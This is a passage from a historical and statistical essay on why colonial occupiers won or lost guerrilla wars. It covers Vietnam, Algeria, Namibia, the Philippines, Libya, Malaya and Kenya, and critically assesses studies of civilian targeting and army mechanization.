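France still had a large army in Indochina and could have fought on. But the war had lasted more than seven years, the United States was paying for most of it, and French conscripts did not serve there. The government fell in June, and the new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, promised to resign if he could not reach a settlement within about a month. In July the Geneva agreements divided Vietnam and left the communists in control of the north. About 21,000 soldiers from metropolitan France had died in the war, along with at least 50,000 legionnaires, Africans and Indochinese who fought for France.

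Guerrilla warfare helped make the victory at Dien Bien Phu possible by tying down tens of thousands of French troops in small posts, mostly in the delta, which left few free to relieve the valley. But Giap also needed divisions, howitzers and a supply line to China, because men with rifles and mines could not have taken the valley.

### Vietnam: the American war and the fall of Saigon

Fighting resumed in the south at the end of the 1950s against a US-backed government. Southern guerrillas, whom their enemies called the Viet Cong, did most of the early fighting under direction from Hanoi. The North sent them men and weapons along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes through Laos and Cambodia. American combat units arrived in March 1965, and by early 1969 the United States had about 543,000 military personnel in South Vietnam. It bombed the North heavily but never invaded, largely because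 it feared China would intervene as it had in Korea.

American troops won most of the large battles. They could not stop the North from replacing its losses, and their firepower killed many of the villagers whose support the Saigon government needed. (Researchers have since compared bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones to measure the effect.)

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet new year holiday, about 80,000 communist troops attacked more than 100 towns and cities. North Vietnam's leaders hoped the townspeople would join them and bring down the South Vietnamese government, but there was no general uprising. American and South Vietnamese forces retook most places within days, though the battle for the old capital, Hue, lasted more than three weeks. The attackers lost tens of thousands of men that year. Southern guerrilla units suffered so badly that northern soldiers increasingly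 had to fill their ranks.

Tet was a military defeat for the communists, but it did more damage to the American government. Officials had spent the previous months telling the public the war was going well, and support in polls had already been falling as the death toll rose. At the end of March President Lyndon Johnson restricted the bombing of the North, called for talks and announced that he would not run again. His successor, Richard Nixon, began to bring troops home in 1969 and gave more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese army.

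By 1972 the war looked less like an insurgency. That spring the North attacked across the border with tanks, heavy artillery and most of its regular army. The South held, with the help of massive American air strikes. Under the Paris agreement of January 1973, the last American combat troops left the country, while well over 100,000 northern soldiers stayed in the South.

In March 1975, two years after American combat troops had left, North Vietnamese divisions attacked the Central Highlands. South Vietnam's president ordered a hasty retreat that became a rout, and on 30 April northern tanks drove into the grounds of the presidential palace in Saigon.

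Historians agree that guerrillas did not take Saigon, but they still argue about whether South Vietnam could have survived. Some believe that it had largely contained the guerrillas by 1972 and fell because Congress cut its aid and barred further American military action. Others think that its government was too corrupt, and its army too dependent on American supplies and aircraft, to stand alone for long. The battles of 1972 give each side some support, because the South stopped a full-scale invasion but needed a great deal of American air power to do so.

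More than 58,000 Americans and perhaps 250,000 South Vietnamese soldiers died. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put deaths among communist fighters at 1.1 million. Estimates of all Vietnamese deaths, including civilians, range from about one million to more than three million.

The Vietnamese communists seem to have needed a neighbour that could supply heavy weapons, a home territory that the Americans would not invade, a regular army, and the ability to replace enormous losses. Only the ability to replace losses was clearly present in all three wars. Haiti's rebels had no friendly neighbour on land, although British and American traders sold them arms. Algeria's rebels had friendly neighbours on both sides, but France eventually stopped most of the weapons and men at the border.

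Whether rebels needed a regular army depended on what the occupier left behind. The United States left a separate government in Saigon with a large army, which the communists still had to defeat. France governed Algeria directly, so its departure left no comparable government for the rebels to overthrow. Guerrillas who can persuade a foreign power to leave may still be unable to beat its local allies.

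### Algeria, 1954–1962

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954, less than six months after the fall of Dien Bien Phu, with about 70 small attacks across Algeria. France had much more to lose there than in Indochina, because about a million European settlers lived among roughly nine million Muslims and French law treated northern Algeria as part of France. This time the government did send conscripts, and from 1956 it kept more than 400,000 soldiers in the country for most of the war.

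In September 1956 the FLN began planting bombs in cafés and other public places in Algiers, partly to attract attention abroad. The following January the government gave police powers in the city to General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers. They sealed off the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, and made a resident of each block responsible for reporting who lived there. They arrested thousands of people and tortured many of them for names, which led to more arrests. By October they had killed or captured the leaders of the bombing network.

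Massu had found a way around the identification problem in one city, Algiers, but his methods did great harm. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official there who resigned over the army's methods, counted 3,024 people who had disappeared after arrest. Some historians question his figure, but no one seriously disputes that the army tortured suspects on a large scale. Reports of the torture turned many people in France against the war and helped the FLN win support abroad.

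The army also cut the guerrillas off from their sanctuaries. Tunisia and Morocco had become independent in 1956, and the FLN trained and armed troops in both. In 1957 the French built the Morice Line along the Tunisian border, an electrified fence with barbed wire, minefields and constant patrols. They built a similar barrier along the Moroccan border. When FLN units tried to break through from Tunisia in the first five months of 1958, about 2,400 of their fighters and 279 French soldiers died. Thousands of trained fighters then spent the rest of the war outside Algeria, unable to reach the guerrillas inside.

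General Maurice Challe began his offensive in February 1959. Earlier commanders had tended to sweep an area and leave, and the guerrillas then came back. Challe concentrated his best troops in one region at a time, working broadly from west to east, and kept them there for weeks or months. Small tracking units, many of them Algerian, followed the guerrillas and called in paratroopers by helicopter. About 60,000 Algerian auxiliaries, known as harkis, took part. During the war the army also moved about two million villagers into camps, where they could no longer feed or hide the guerrillas.

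The offensive largely worked. By 1960 the guerrillas inside Algeria survived mainly in small, poorly supplied bands. That June, the leaders of one of the FLN's six military districts went secretly to Paris to discuss a separate ceasefire with the French president, Charles de Gaulle.

By then de Gaulle had already promised Algerians self-determination. He had come to power in 1958, after settlers and army officers in Algiers revolted against a government they suspected of preparing to negotiate, and they expected him to keep Algeria French. He made the promise in September 1959, while Challe's campaign was going well. In December 1960 huge Muslim crowds carrying FLN flags filled the streets of Algiers and other cities, which made it hard to claim that the army had won over the population as well as the countryside. French voters approved self-determination the next month by about three to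 one.

In April 1961 Challe and three other retired generals seized Algiers to stop the policy. Many conscripts heard de Gaulle condemn the coup on their transistor radios and refused to follow its leaders. The coup collapsed within days. France and the FLN agreed on a ceasefire in March 1962, and Algeria became independent that July.

The French army's victory in Algeria would have lasted only as long as several hundred thousand soldiers stayed to enforce it, though many French officers believed that politicians had thrown it away. The main alternative was to give nine million Muslims full and equal citizenship, with a large share of the seats in the French parliament, and de Gaulle did not want that either. He also wanted the money and the army for other purposes, including nuclear weapons and a stronger position in Europe. In April 1961 he told reporters that Algeria cost France more than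 it brought in.

Other historians give more weight to diplomacy. The FLN set up a government in exile in 1958, won recognition from many states and kept the war on the UN agenda, while the United States grew impatient with its French ally. Diplomacy probably mattered more as the guerrillas weakened, because it kept the FLN as France's only plausible negotiating partner after the FLN had lost most of its strength inside Algeria.

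About 25,000 French soldiers died, many of them in accidents. The Algerian government puts Algerian deaths at 1.5 million, but most historians estimate a few hundred thousand. France left behind most of the harkis, Algerians who had served with its forces, and estimates of how many died in reprisals after the ceasefire run from about 10,000 to 150,000. Most of the settlers fled to France within months.

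The table lists the conditions that seem to have mattered most in Algeria and checks them against the other two cases.

| Condition in Algeria | Haiti | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| The insurgents kept an organization that the occupier could not reach | Yes, in the colony's own mountains | Yes, in the North and in neighbouring countries |
| The occupier would not offer terms that most people could accept | Yes, once people expected slavery to return | Less clearly, since many southerners supported the Saigon government |
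| Leaders or voters at home decided that the war was not worth its cost | No, though Britain had earlier left for this reason | Yes, in both France and the United States |
| The occupier could survive the loss of the territory | Yes | Yes |

The first and last conditions held in all three countries. The last is easy to overlook because it was true of nearly every overseas colony. Bonaparte lost Saint-Domingue, sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803 and went on to conquer much of Europe. De Gaulle's France was arguably stronger without Algeria, but the settlers there were about to lose their homes. In the last months of the war, after the French state had decided to leave, the settlers' underground army, the OAS, was still bombing and shooting to keep Algeria.

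## Case histories of defeat: how occupiers crushed revolts

Occupiers won most colonial wars before the First World War and some of the later ones. The five revolts described here lost to Germany, the United States, Italy and, twice, Britain. In each war the occupier could not pick out the guerrillas, so it moved, fenced in or killed the people around them. The measures ranged from guarded villages in Malaya to genocide in German South West Africa. Two of the five colonies still became independent within a few years.

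### German South West Africa, 1904–1908

In 1884 Germany claimed what is now Namibia. About 70,000 to 80,000 Herero, most of them cattle herders, lived in the centre of the country, and 15,000 to 20,000 Nama lived further south. Settlers and traders gradually took Herero land and cattle, and colonial courts rarely punished whites who killed or raped Africans. The Herero rose on 12 January 1904, while much of the small garrison was fighting elsewhere. Within days they controlled the centre of the colony except for the forts. They killed 123 Germans, though on their leaders' orders they generally spared women, children and missionaries.

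The Herero did not take the forts, which gave Germany time to send reinforcements. The government in Berlin thought the governor, Theodor Leutwein, too lenient and gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha. In August Trotha attacked at Waterberg, where much of the Herero nation had gathered with families and cattle, apparently expecting a peace offer. Most of them broke out and fled east into the Omaheke, a largely waterless region. German troops followed, shot stragglers and occupied the waterholes along the desert's edge. On 2 October Trotha announced that his men would shoot any Herero found in the colony, armed or not. He told the troops to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, though they could only run into the desert.

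Zimmerer (2024), in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, argues that Trotha meant to destroy the Herero from the start. The historian Isabel Hull gives more weight to the German army's habits and the course of the campaign. Trotha had rejected Leutwein's plea for negotiations before the battle at Waterberg, which supports Zimmerer's view.

Even so, small groups of Herero kept slipping back past the German posts, where typhus and malaria were spreading, and in December the emperor revoked the order. The army then interned the survivors and used them as forced labour. It counted 7,682 prisoner deaths between October 1904 and March 1907, or 30 to 50 percent of everyone interned. The worst camp was on Shark Island, off the southern coast. The death rate among its prisoners fell sharply in 1907, when a new commander moved them to the mainland.

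The Nama had supplied Germany with auxiliaries, but they rebelled in the autumn of 1904 and fought as guerrillas. About 2,000 of them tied down 14,000 German soldiers and took refuge in British territory. Their best-known leader, Hendrik Witbooi, died in battle in 1905. Many of his followers surrendered on a promise that they could settle in their home district, but the Germans sent them to Shark Island instead. The last important leader, Simon Kooper, accepted payment in 1908 to stay in exile.

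Rough estimates of Herero deaths run as high as 65,000, or 80 percent of their population, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. About 10,000 Nama died, or half their population. Germany lost about 1,400 soldiers, nearly half to disease.

### The Philippines, 1899–1902

The United States bought the Philippines from Spain in 1898, although nationalists under Emilio Aguinaldo had already declared independence. Fighting began in February 1899. The Filipino army lost the open battles, and by the end of the year Aguinaldo had turned to guerrilla warfare. More than 126,000 American soldiers served in the war, according to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *The Philippine Insurrection*. About 1,000 died in combat or of wounds, and 3,000 of disease and other causes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philippine Insurrection* estimates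 that about 20,000 Filipino combatants died, and that violence, famine and disease killed as many as 200,000 civilians.

No foreign power armed the Filipino guerrillas, and American gunboats made it hard to move men and rifles between islands. The guerrillas had hoped that American voters would elect William Jennings Bryan, who opposed annexation, but President William McKinley beat him in November 1900.

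The Americans also found collaborators. Wealthy Filipinos founded a party that favoured American rule, local men held office in the towns, and rebels who surrendered could get amnesty. Filipino scouts captured Aguinaldo in March 1901 by pretending to be his reinforcements. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald, 2023) reports that the army encouraged other scouts to torture civilians for information.

The harshest American campaigns of the Philippine-American War came last. In September 1901 guerrillas and townspeople killed 48 American soldiers at Balangiga, on the island of Samar, and the army retaliated by devastating much of the island. In Batangas province, where General Miguel Malvar was still fighting, General J. Franklin Bell ordered civilians into guarded zones, and his troops destroyed food and houses outside them. Thousands of civilians died, and Malvar surrendered in April 1902. *Ending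 an Insurgency Violently* (Bruno, 2010) describes the operations in Samar and Batangas as punitive campaigns within a successful war.

Most other provinces were quiet by then, so mass internment mainly ended a war that was already largely won. Secretary of War Elihu Root credited American policy both for making war hopeless for the rebels and for "making peace attractive".

### Libya, 1923–1932

Italy invaded Libya in 1911 but for years held little beyond the coast. It made agreements with the Sanusi, a Muslim religious order with great authority among the nomads of Cyrenaica, the eastern region. Mussolini's government broke with the order in 1923. Omar al-Mukhtar, a Sanusi teacher in his sixties, then led the resistance from the wooded hills known as the Green Mountain. He seldom had more than about a thousand men at a time, while Italy had more than 10,000 troops in the region, many of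 them Eritreans, as well as aircraft and armoured cars.

For several years the Italians chased Omar al-Mukhtar's bands in Libya without destroying them. Nomads who had formally submitted to Italy still gave the guerrillas food, taxes and recruits, and supplies came across the border from Egypt. In 1930 General Rodolfo Graziani stopped trying to tell loyal nomads from disloyal ones and forced them all out of the hills.

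The Italians sent more than half of Cyrenaica's nomads to concentration camps, according to *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency* (Plakoudas, 2015). Guards shot stragglers on the desert march, and 40 percent of the prisoners died of disease and starvation within three years. Historians commonly estimate that about 100,000 people entered the camps, which would mean about 40,000 deaths. In 1931 the Italians also built a barbed-wire fence about 270 kilometres long on the Egyptian border.

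The guerrillas could no longer get food from the nomads or supplies from Egypt. The Italians captured al-Mukhtar that September and hanged him in front of thousands of prisoners at one of the camps. In January 1932 they declared the war over.

### Malaya, 1948–1960

The Malayan Communist Party began its revolt against Britain in 1948, armed partly with weapons left from its wartime fight against Japan. Its army had about 8,000 fighters at its peak. Nearly all were ethnic Chinese, and they got much of their food from Chinese squatters who farmed along the edge of the jungle. Most Malays, the largest group in the country, opposed them. They received no significant aid from China, and Malaya's only land border was with Thailand.

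In Malaya, soldiers and police outnumbered the guerrillas by more than ten to one, and a part-time Home Guard eventually added more than 200,000 local men. From 1950 the British moved nearly 500,000 people into fenced settlements called New Villages. Guards searched workers at the gates for smuggled rice. In some districts the authorities cooked all the rice centrally, because cooked rice soon spoils in the heat. Hungry guerrillas had to come close to the villages, where soldiers could ambush them. The police also paid large rewards for information, some of it from guerrillas who had surrendered.

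By the official count, about 6,700 guerrillas, 1,900 soldiers and police, and nearly 2,500 civilians died in the Malayan Emergency. Britain combined military force with political concessions. It widened Chinese access to citizenship in 1952, held elections in 1955 and granted independence in 1957. Small groups of communists fought on, and the state of emergency ended in 1960.

### Kenya, 1952–1960

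White settlers had taken much of Kenya's best farmland. Many Kikuyu, the colony's largest ethnic group, worked it as labour tenants or lived in crowded reserves. A secret movement known as Mau Mau began killing chiefs and other collaborators, and Britain declared a state of emergency in October 1952. At least 12,000 fighters went into the forests, many with home-made guns or none, and they had no foreign supplier. Britain had about 10,000 British and African soldiers, 21,000 police and a Kikuyu Home Guard of 25,000 to fight them.

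In April 1954 the army sealed off Nairobi and detained more than 20,000 people, while hooded informers picked out suspects. The authorities also moved about a million Kikuyu into guarded villages. They held at least 80,000 people in detention camps during the emergency, and guards tortured many of them. Former guerrillas joined units that posed as rebel bands to find their old comrades. By the end of 1956 the forest war was largely over.

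The official count of rebel dead was about 11,000, while 32 settlers died. MacDonald cites the demographer John Blacker's estimate of 30,000 to 60,000 excess deaths, well below the 300,000 that some writers have used. Britain rewarded loyal Kikuyu with secure land titles and, in 1957, with the vote, so the revolt was also a civil war among the Kikuyu over who would own land afterwards.

### What decided the five wars

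| War | How the occupier isolated the guerrillas | Outside help | Local recruits | Concessions | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South West Africa | Expulsion into the desert, then camps | British territory gave the Nama a sanctuary | Minor | Almost none | 1990 |
| Philippines | Guarded zones in the last provinces | None of importance | Scouts and police | Amnesty and local office | 1946 |
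| Libya | Camps for over half of Cyrenaica's nomads | From Egypt, until the fence | Some Libyan troops | Almost none after 1923 | 1951 |
| Malaya | New Villages and food control | None of importance | Police and Home Guard | Citizenship, elections and independence | 1957 |
| Kenya | Guarded villages and detention camps | None | Kikuyu Home Guard | Land and votes for loyalists | 1963 |

Germany and Italy won by destroying or interning most of the population that supported the guerrillas. The United States relied more on collaborators and concessions. In Malaya and Kenya, Britain combined mass resettlement with local recruits, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Local recruits probably help in general. In a dissertation on insurgencies that ended between 1945 and 2006, Peić found that governments that armed civilians in local defence units were 53 percent more likely to win.

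Isolation from outside supply was the closest thing to a common condition in the five defeats, since only the Nama kept a useful sanctuary for most of their war. But isolation and internment did not guarantee that the occupier would keep the colony, as France used both in Algeria and still left.

Britain also left Malaya and Kenya soon after beating the rebels. In Malaya the revolt probably brought independence forward, because Britain wanted to hand power to anti-communist politicians who could undercut the guerrillas. Those politicians formed the government after independence.

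Kenya's case is more disputed. In March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven prisoners to death. The scandal damaged the British government, which accepted less than a year later that Kenya would have African majority rule. Yet neighbouring Tanganyika and Uganda became independent in 1961 and 1962 without a comparable revolt. Mau Mau may therefore have mattered less for the date of independence than for who ruled afterwards. The settlers had needed British troops to save them, which weakened their claim to govern Kenya on their own.

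The other three revolts had weaker links to independence. Libya became independent after Italy lost the Second World War. But the Sanusi leader, Idris, had survived in exile in Egypt and raised troops for Britain, which promised in 1942 that Cyrenaica would not return to Italian rule. He became Libya's first king. The Philippines became independent 44 years after Malvar's surrender. South African troops took South West Africa from Germany in 1915, and Namibians had to fight a separate war against South Africa for independence.

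### Colonies that needed workers and colonies that wanted land

Leutwein and Trotha disagreed about what South West Africa was for. Leutwein said that Germany needed the Herero as labourers and cattle breeders. Trotha replied that the colony was supposed to be for white settlers, who should do the work themselves. Leutwein wanted the Herero "politically dead" and confined to reserves, but his plans for the colony depended on their survival.

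People whose labour and taxes support a colony can hurt the occupier by fleeing, striking or refusing to pay. The occupier also loses income when it kills them. An occupier that mainly wants their land for settlers loses little if they die or leave, and may even prefer it.

A made-up example shows how this limits what resistance can win. Suppose a district's land is worth 10 million a year to the occupier whoever lives there, and its inhabitants' labour and taxes are worth another 20 million. If resistance costs the occupier 5 million a year, the occupier keeps 25 million by ruling the inhabitants and only 10 million by expelling them. It would therefore gain from any concession that bought peace for less than 5 million a year. Stronger resistance could win larger concessions, up to the 20 million a year that the occupier would lose by expelling the inhabitants.

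Now suppose settlers do most of the work and the inhabitants contribute only 2 million. If the inhabitants resist as before, the occupier keeps 7 million by ruling them and 10 million by expelling them. It would concede at most 2 million for peace, however hard the inhabitants fought. Resistance that costs the occupier more than that only makes expulsion more attractive. The example ignores the cost of expulsion, foreign protests and any moral limits, all of which could protect the inhabitants.

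The five wars loosely fit a pattern in which a larger share of people died where occupiers wanted land than where they needed labour. Perhaps 80 percent of the Herero died, as did about a fifth of the population of Cyrenaica, where Italy wanted the Green Mountain for Italian farmers. About 3 percent died in the Philippines and well under 1 percent in Malaya, where rubber estates and tin mines needed workers. Kenya's settlers wanted both land and labour, and 2 to 5 percent of the Kikuyu died. Zimmerer quotes an 1880 newspaper article describing how settlers in Queensland, who wanted pasture, treated Aboriginal people as a "useless race".

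An occupier can also act against its own economic interest. Leutwein later complained that the war had destroyed all the Herero's cattle and two-thirds of the African workforce, both of which the colony's economy needed. Being useful gives people little protection if the general in command doesn't care, and even less if the occupier can replace them. Leclerc was ready to kill much of Saint-Domingue's workforce, which planters had always replenished with slaves from Africa.

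MacDonald's data give the argument some support. In his statistical model, occupiers were 61 percentage points more likely to target civilians in settler colonies than in colonies they ruled directly through their own officials. But he counts a colony as a settler colony if Europeans made up more than 0.5 percent of the population, and that threshold does not show whether the settlers wanted land or workers. Settlers could also make a war more brutal because they served in militias and had more extreme aims than the government. Civilians in colonies without settlers were not necessarily safe either, since occupiers were 34 points more likely to target them when ruling through local chiefs and similar intermediaries than when ruling directly.

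### Did terror work?

A government that cannot find guerrillas may attack the civilians who feed and shelter them, because those civilians are "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal", in the words of the political scientist Benjamin Valentino (quoted in Political Violence at Glance, *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, 2012). In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay tested this idea on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. It was much more likely still when the guerrillas had strong active support from local people or posed a major military threat.

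This shows when governments kill civilians on a large scale, but not whether doing so helps them win. Comparing win rates would not settle that either. Governments tend to resort to mass killing in their hardest wars, which makes it look less effective than it is. But a government also needs a good deal of control to kill or intern a whole population, so it might have won anyway.

MacDonald collected evidence on 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. States targeted civilians in 76 percent of them, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. They burned villages in 72 percent, destroyed food in 45 percent and forcibly resettled people in 31 percent. Mass killing, which he defines as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, occurred in 12 percent of the colonial cases and 6 percent of the cases between states.

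In his figures, the share of colonial wars in which states targeted civilians rose from 69 percent in the nineteenth century to 87 percent in the twentieth, as occupiers began to lose more often. The share with mass killing rose from 8 to 21 percent. Better records may explain part of the increase, but it is hard to argue from these numbers that occupiers lost more often because they had given up terror. Terror was so common that many winners and many losers must have used it.

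The rates depend heavily on the historical sources. The political scientist Alexander Downes had earlier found that colonial powers targeted civilians in only 29 percent of 84 wars. MacDonald attributes the gap to his larger sample and to recent research on campaigns historians once considered restrained, such as Britain's suppression of the Arab revolt in Palestine. MacDonald's higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since colonial officials often hid such violence.

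In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes uses the second Boer War to examine when indiscriminate violence succeeds. Britain burned farms and put Boer civilians in camps, where many thousands died. According to Plakoudas, Downes holds that such violence succeeds only when the population and area are small, the insurgents have no access to outside allies, and the population is already committed to the insurgents. The last condition matters because violence cannot drive many more people to the rebels if nearly everyone already supports them.

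Cyrenaica met most of these conditions once the fence was up. Batangas did too, although the Philippines as a whole did not. South West Africa is a problem for the theory, because the colony was larger than Germany itself. Trotha's cordon did fail partly because of the distances, but Germany still won by interning the survivors. In Algeria the population was about nine million and the insurgents had an organization abroad, so France was much less likely to end the revolt by terror. (Studies of single villages can measure the effects of bombing and shelling more precisely than comparisons of whole wars.)

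An occupier that ends a revolt through terror can still lose the territory afterward. Ottoman forces crushed a Bulgarian rising within about two months in 1876, but their massacres caused outrage in Europe. Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire the next year and won, and the Ottomans had to recognize an autonomous Bulgarian state. The killing of the Herero also caused protests in Germany and abroad, but no other state went to war over it.

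### Hazelton's argument about coercion and reform

In *Bullets Not Ballots*, Hazelton argues that counterinsurgents do not succeed by winning over the population with better government, as Western governments have often hoped. She studies five victories over insurgents that writers often credit to reform: in Malaya, in the civil wars in Greece and El Salvador, against the Huks in the Philippines, and against rebels in Dhofar, Oman.

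In Hazelton's account, the government first makes small concessions to rival elites, such as warlords and regional leaders, who supply fighters and information. It then uses force to cut off the insurgents' resources, often by controlling civilians, and attacks the insurgents until they can no longer fight or no longer want to. Reforms contribute little, partly because they would take wealth and power from the elites whose help the government needs. Hazelton presents this as an explanation and says she does not recommend it.

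The order of events in Malaya supports her. Britain had moved most of the squatters by early 1952, and guerrilla attacks fell steeply over the next two years. The national election and independence came later, so they can't have caused that fall, although people already expected Britain to leave eventually.

But studying mainly victories makes it hard to know whether coercion and elite deals caused them. France used both in Algeria and still gave up the country in 1962. By 1960, it had nearly met Hazelton's standard for a successful campaign, which is that the insurgents become marginal and the government stays in power.

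Independence was also a much larger concession than a deal with a few leaders. The alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties that negotiated it had won 51 of the 52 elected seats in 1955. Its leaders were the elites Britain needed, which fits Hazelton's argument, but their value to Britain depended on their followers, many of whom they might have lost by opposing independence. Britain could probably have beaten the communists in the jungle without promising to leave, but it would then have risked a second conflict with the Malays and Chinese who had helped it win.

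RAND, an American research organization, provided broader evidence by studying 30 insurgencies fought between 1978 and 2008. According to Plakoudas's summary, mass violence against civilians often succeeded militarily in the short run but had harmful effects later, including new outbreaks of fighting. RAND has since replaced that study with one of 71 insurgencies, so the finding deserves only moderate weight. It is also compatible with much of Hazelton's argument, which concerns how governments defeat insurgencies, not whether the peace lasts.

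## Why occupiers began to lose: statistical comparisons across wars

Occupiers used terror even more often in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, so abandoning it cannot be why they began to lose. Researchers have compared hundreds of wars to find a better explanation, and three stand out. Lyall and Wilson argue that armies lost touch with civilians once they began to travel in vehicles. MacDonald argues that the politics of empire began to work against occupiers. Arreguin-Toft argues that weaker sides increasingly chose strategies that a stronger army's usual methods fail against.

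All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different things. If vehicles caused the losses, home governments with mechanized armies should have fared worse too, not just occupiers. If the politics of empire caused them, occupiers should have fared worst. If strategy caused them, results should depend on how each side fought, regardless of who ruled the country.

### How vehicles may have cost armies information

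Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder where they fought, by buying, requisitioning or looting it. Lyall and Wilson argue that this "foraging" unintentionally helped them against guerrillas. Soldiers who needed grain every few days had to deal with the people who grew it, and so learned local languages, quarrels and loyalties. Most soldiers were also infantry, so an army could keep many men in contact with villagers.

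The First World War made foot soldiers highly vulnerable, and armies turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft. Lyall and Wilson date the era of mechanized armies from November 1917, when British forces combined tanks, aircraft and artillery at Cambrai in France. Villages cannot supply fuel or spare parts, so a mechanized army depends on a long supply line from home. More of its soldiers drive, repair and guard machines, which leaves fewer to walk through villages, and it tends to live on large bases. It therefore knows less about the people around it, which makes the identification problem harder.

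Lyall and Wilson think railways first began to hurt occupiers' chances of winning. Railways let armies stock depots in distant wars from the 1870s, and states used them in 22 of the 119 wars before 1918. On a scale where a loss scores 0, a draw 1 and a win 2, armies that only foraged averaged 1.68 and armies with railways 1.41. The difference is suggestive but just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Only wars from 1871 onwards could count as railway wars, so the gap may also reflect other changes late in the century.

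The claim that foraging armies were selective is open to doubt. They often burned villages, which an army can do without knowing who the guerrillas are. Napoleon's troops in Spain lived off the land, and their looting helped turn peasants into guerrillas. Foraging could teach soldiers about a population while also making people hate them. Lyall and Wilson need to show only that foraging armies were better informed than later ones. This is plausible, but they have no direct measure of what nineteenth-century armies knew.

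### What the mechanization regressions show

Lyall and Wilson do have a measure of mechanization for 167 wars that states fought between 1918 and 2005. They divide the number of soldiers in the state's armed forces by its number of armoured vehicles, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns. They then sort the results into four levels of roughly equal size:

| Level | Soldiers per armoured vehicle |
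|---|---|
| 1 (least mechanized) | More than 834 |
| 2 | 288 to 833 |
| 3 | 109 to 287 |
| 4 (most mechanized) | 11 to 108 |

The figures come from the year before each war, so the war could not have affected them. But they describe a state's whole army, which may differ from the force it sent. Britain, for example, could keep most of its tanks in Germany while its infantry patrolled the Malayan jungle on foot.

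Lyall and Wilson then use regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of mechanization while holding other factors constant. These include outside support for the insurgents, the state's power and system of government, the altitude of the war zone, its distance from the capital, and whether the state was an occupier. They report that the expected chance of a state victory falls by 50 percent between the lowest level of mechanization and the highest. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 89 percent, so the effect could be very large or very small.

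Some of their other intervals include impossible values, since a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The interval for the shift from foraging to mechanized warfare extends to a fall of 155 percent, and the one for mechanization since 1945 extends to 116 percent. Even their central estimate for the shift between eras, a fall of 89 percent, is too large, because the coefficient in their regression allows a fall of 83 percent at most. They may have calculated changes in the outcome score, which runs from 0 to 2, and labelled them as changes in probability, but they don't say so.

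The coefficients are a safer guide. They show how each factor changes the odds of a state victory, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. Each step up the mechanization scale multiplies the odds by about 0.74, so three steps multiply them by about 0.41. For a state with a 40 percent chance of winning, three steps lower the odds from 0.67 to 0.27, which is a 21 percent chance. The published figure of 50 percent is therefore about right for mechanization if it means that the chance halves, not that it drops by 50 percentage points.

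The table shows the same calculation for the other main factors. Its last column uses Lyall and Wilson's coefficients and includes the range implied by their margins of error.

| Change | Period | Published fall in the chance of a state victory | What a 40% chance would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the least to the most mechanized army | 1918–2005 | 50% (7 to 89) | 21% (11 to 38) |
| From home government to occupier | 1918–2005 | 59% (27 to 86) | 15% (8 to 27) |
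| From insurgents with no outside support to insurgents with both sanctuary and aid | 1918–2005 | 87% (52 to 119) | 12% (6 to 21) |
| From few or no helicopters to more than 25 | 1945–2005 | 58% (22 to 92) | 15% (7 to 30) |

Occupying a country or facing well-supported insurgents probably put a state at a greater disadvantage than having a highly mechanized army did, although the ranges overlap.

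States that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. Helicopters may not explain this gap, because Lyall and Wilson record helicopters used during the war, not before it, and a state may send them because a war is large or going badly. The United States had thousands of helicopters in Vietnam, but that alone does not explain its defeat.

A made-up example shows how strong this selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose helicopters make no difference, and states win 10 percent of hard wars and 45 percent of easy ones. If 30 of the 32 helicopter wars were hard and only 15 of the 103 others were, states would win about 4 wars with helicopters and 41 without them, which matches the actual record. States seem unlikely to have concentrated helicopters so heavily in hard wars. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all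 of it.

The mechanization result also holds when Lyall and Wilson let the average outcome differ by decade, so it doesn't merely reflect vehicle numbers and insurgent success both rising over the century. It still holds when they control for region, for newly independent states, and for Britain, which fought 43 of the wars and did better than average. Mechanization is almost uncorrelated with a state's power or level of democracy, so it isn't just a sign of a rich or democratic country.

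But even if the effect of mechanization is real, it is too small to explain most of the decline in states' win rate. States won 80 percent of these wars before the First World War. From that baseline, moving from the bottom of the mechanization scale to the middle would reduce the chance of winning to about 72 percent, and moving to the top would reduce it to 62 percent. The actual rate fell to 40 percent or less.

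Lyall and Wilson could reply that an army with no vehicles was much better informed than even the least mechanized modern army. But their variable for the new era records only the date, which they admit is a blunt indicator, so they cannot separate the loss of foraging from everything else that changed around 1918.

### Whether the decline was mainly colonial

According to MacDonald's figures, the share of wars lost outright rose after the First World War by 41 percentage points for occupiers, but by only 16 points for governments fighting rebels at home. If the causes that hurt home governments hurt occupiers equally, they would account for 16 of the occupiers' 41 points. The other 25 would need a cause that applied mainly to foreign rule.

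Mechanization could explain those 25 points if occupiers had more vehicles than home governments, but Lyall and Wilson's data show little sign of that. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen have been at least as mechanized as Britain or the United States. Mechanization could also explain them if relying on vehicles hurt an occupier's chances more than a home government's. This is plausible because a home government's troops often speak the local language even if they seldom leave their vehicles, but Lyall and Wilson report no test of it.

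MacDonald reran Lyall and Wilson's regression for 1800–2005, in which a variable for wars after 1918 shows a large fall in state victories. When he adds a second variable for colonial wars after 1918, the general effect is no longer statistically significant. This leaves only weak evidence for a decline common to all states, although the share of wars that home governments lost did more than double.

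Lyall and Wilson's results point the same way. In their regressions, being an occupier made no measurable difference to a state's chances in wars before 1918, but greatly reduced them in later wars.

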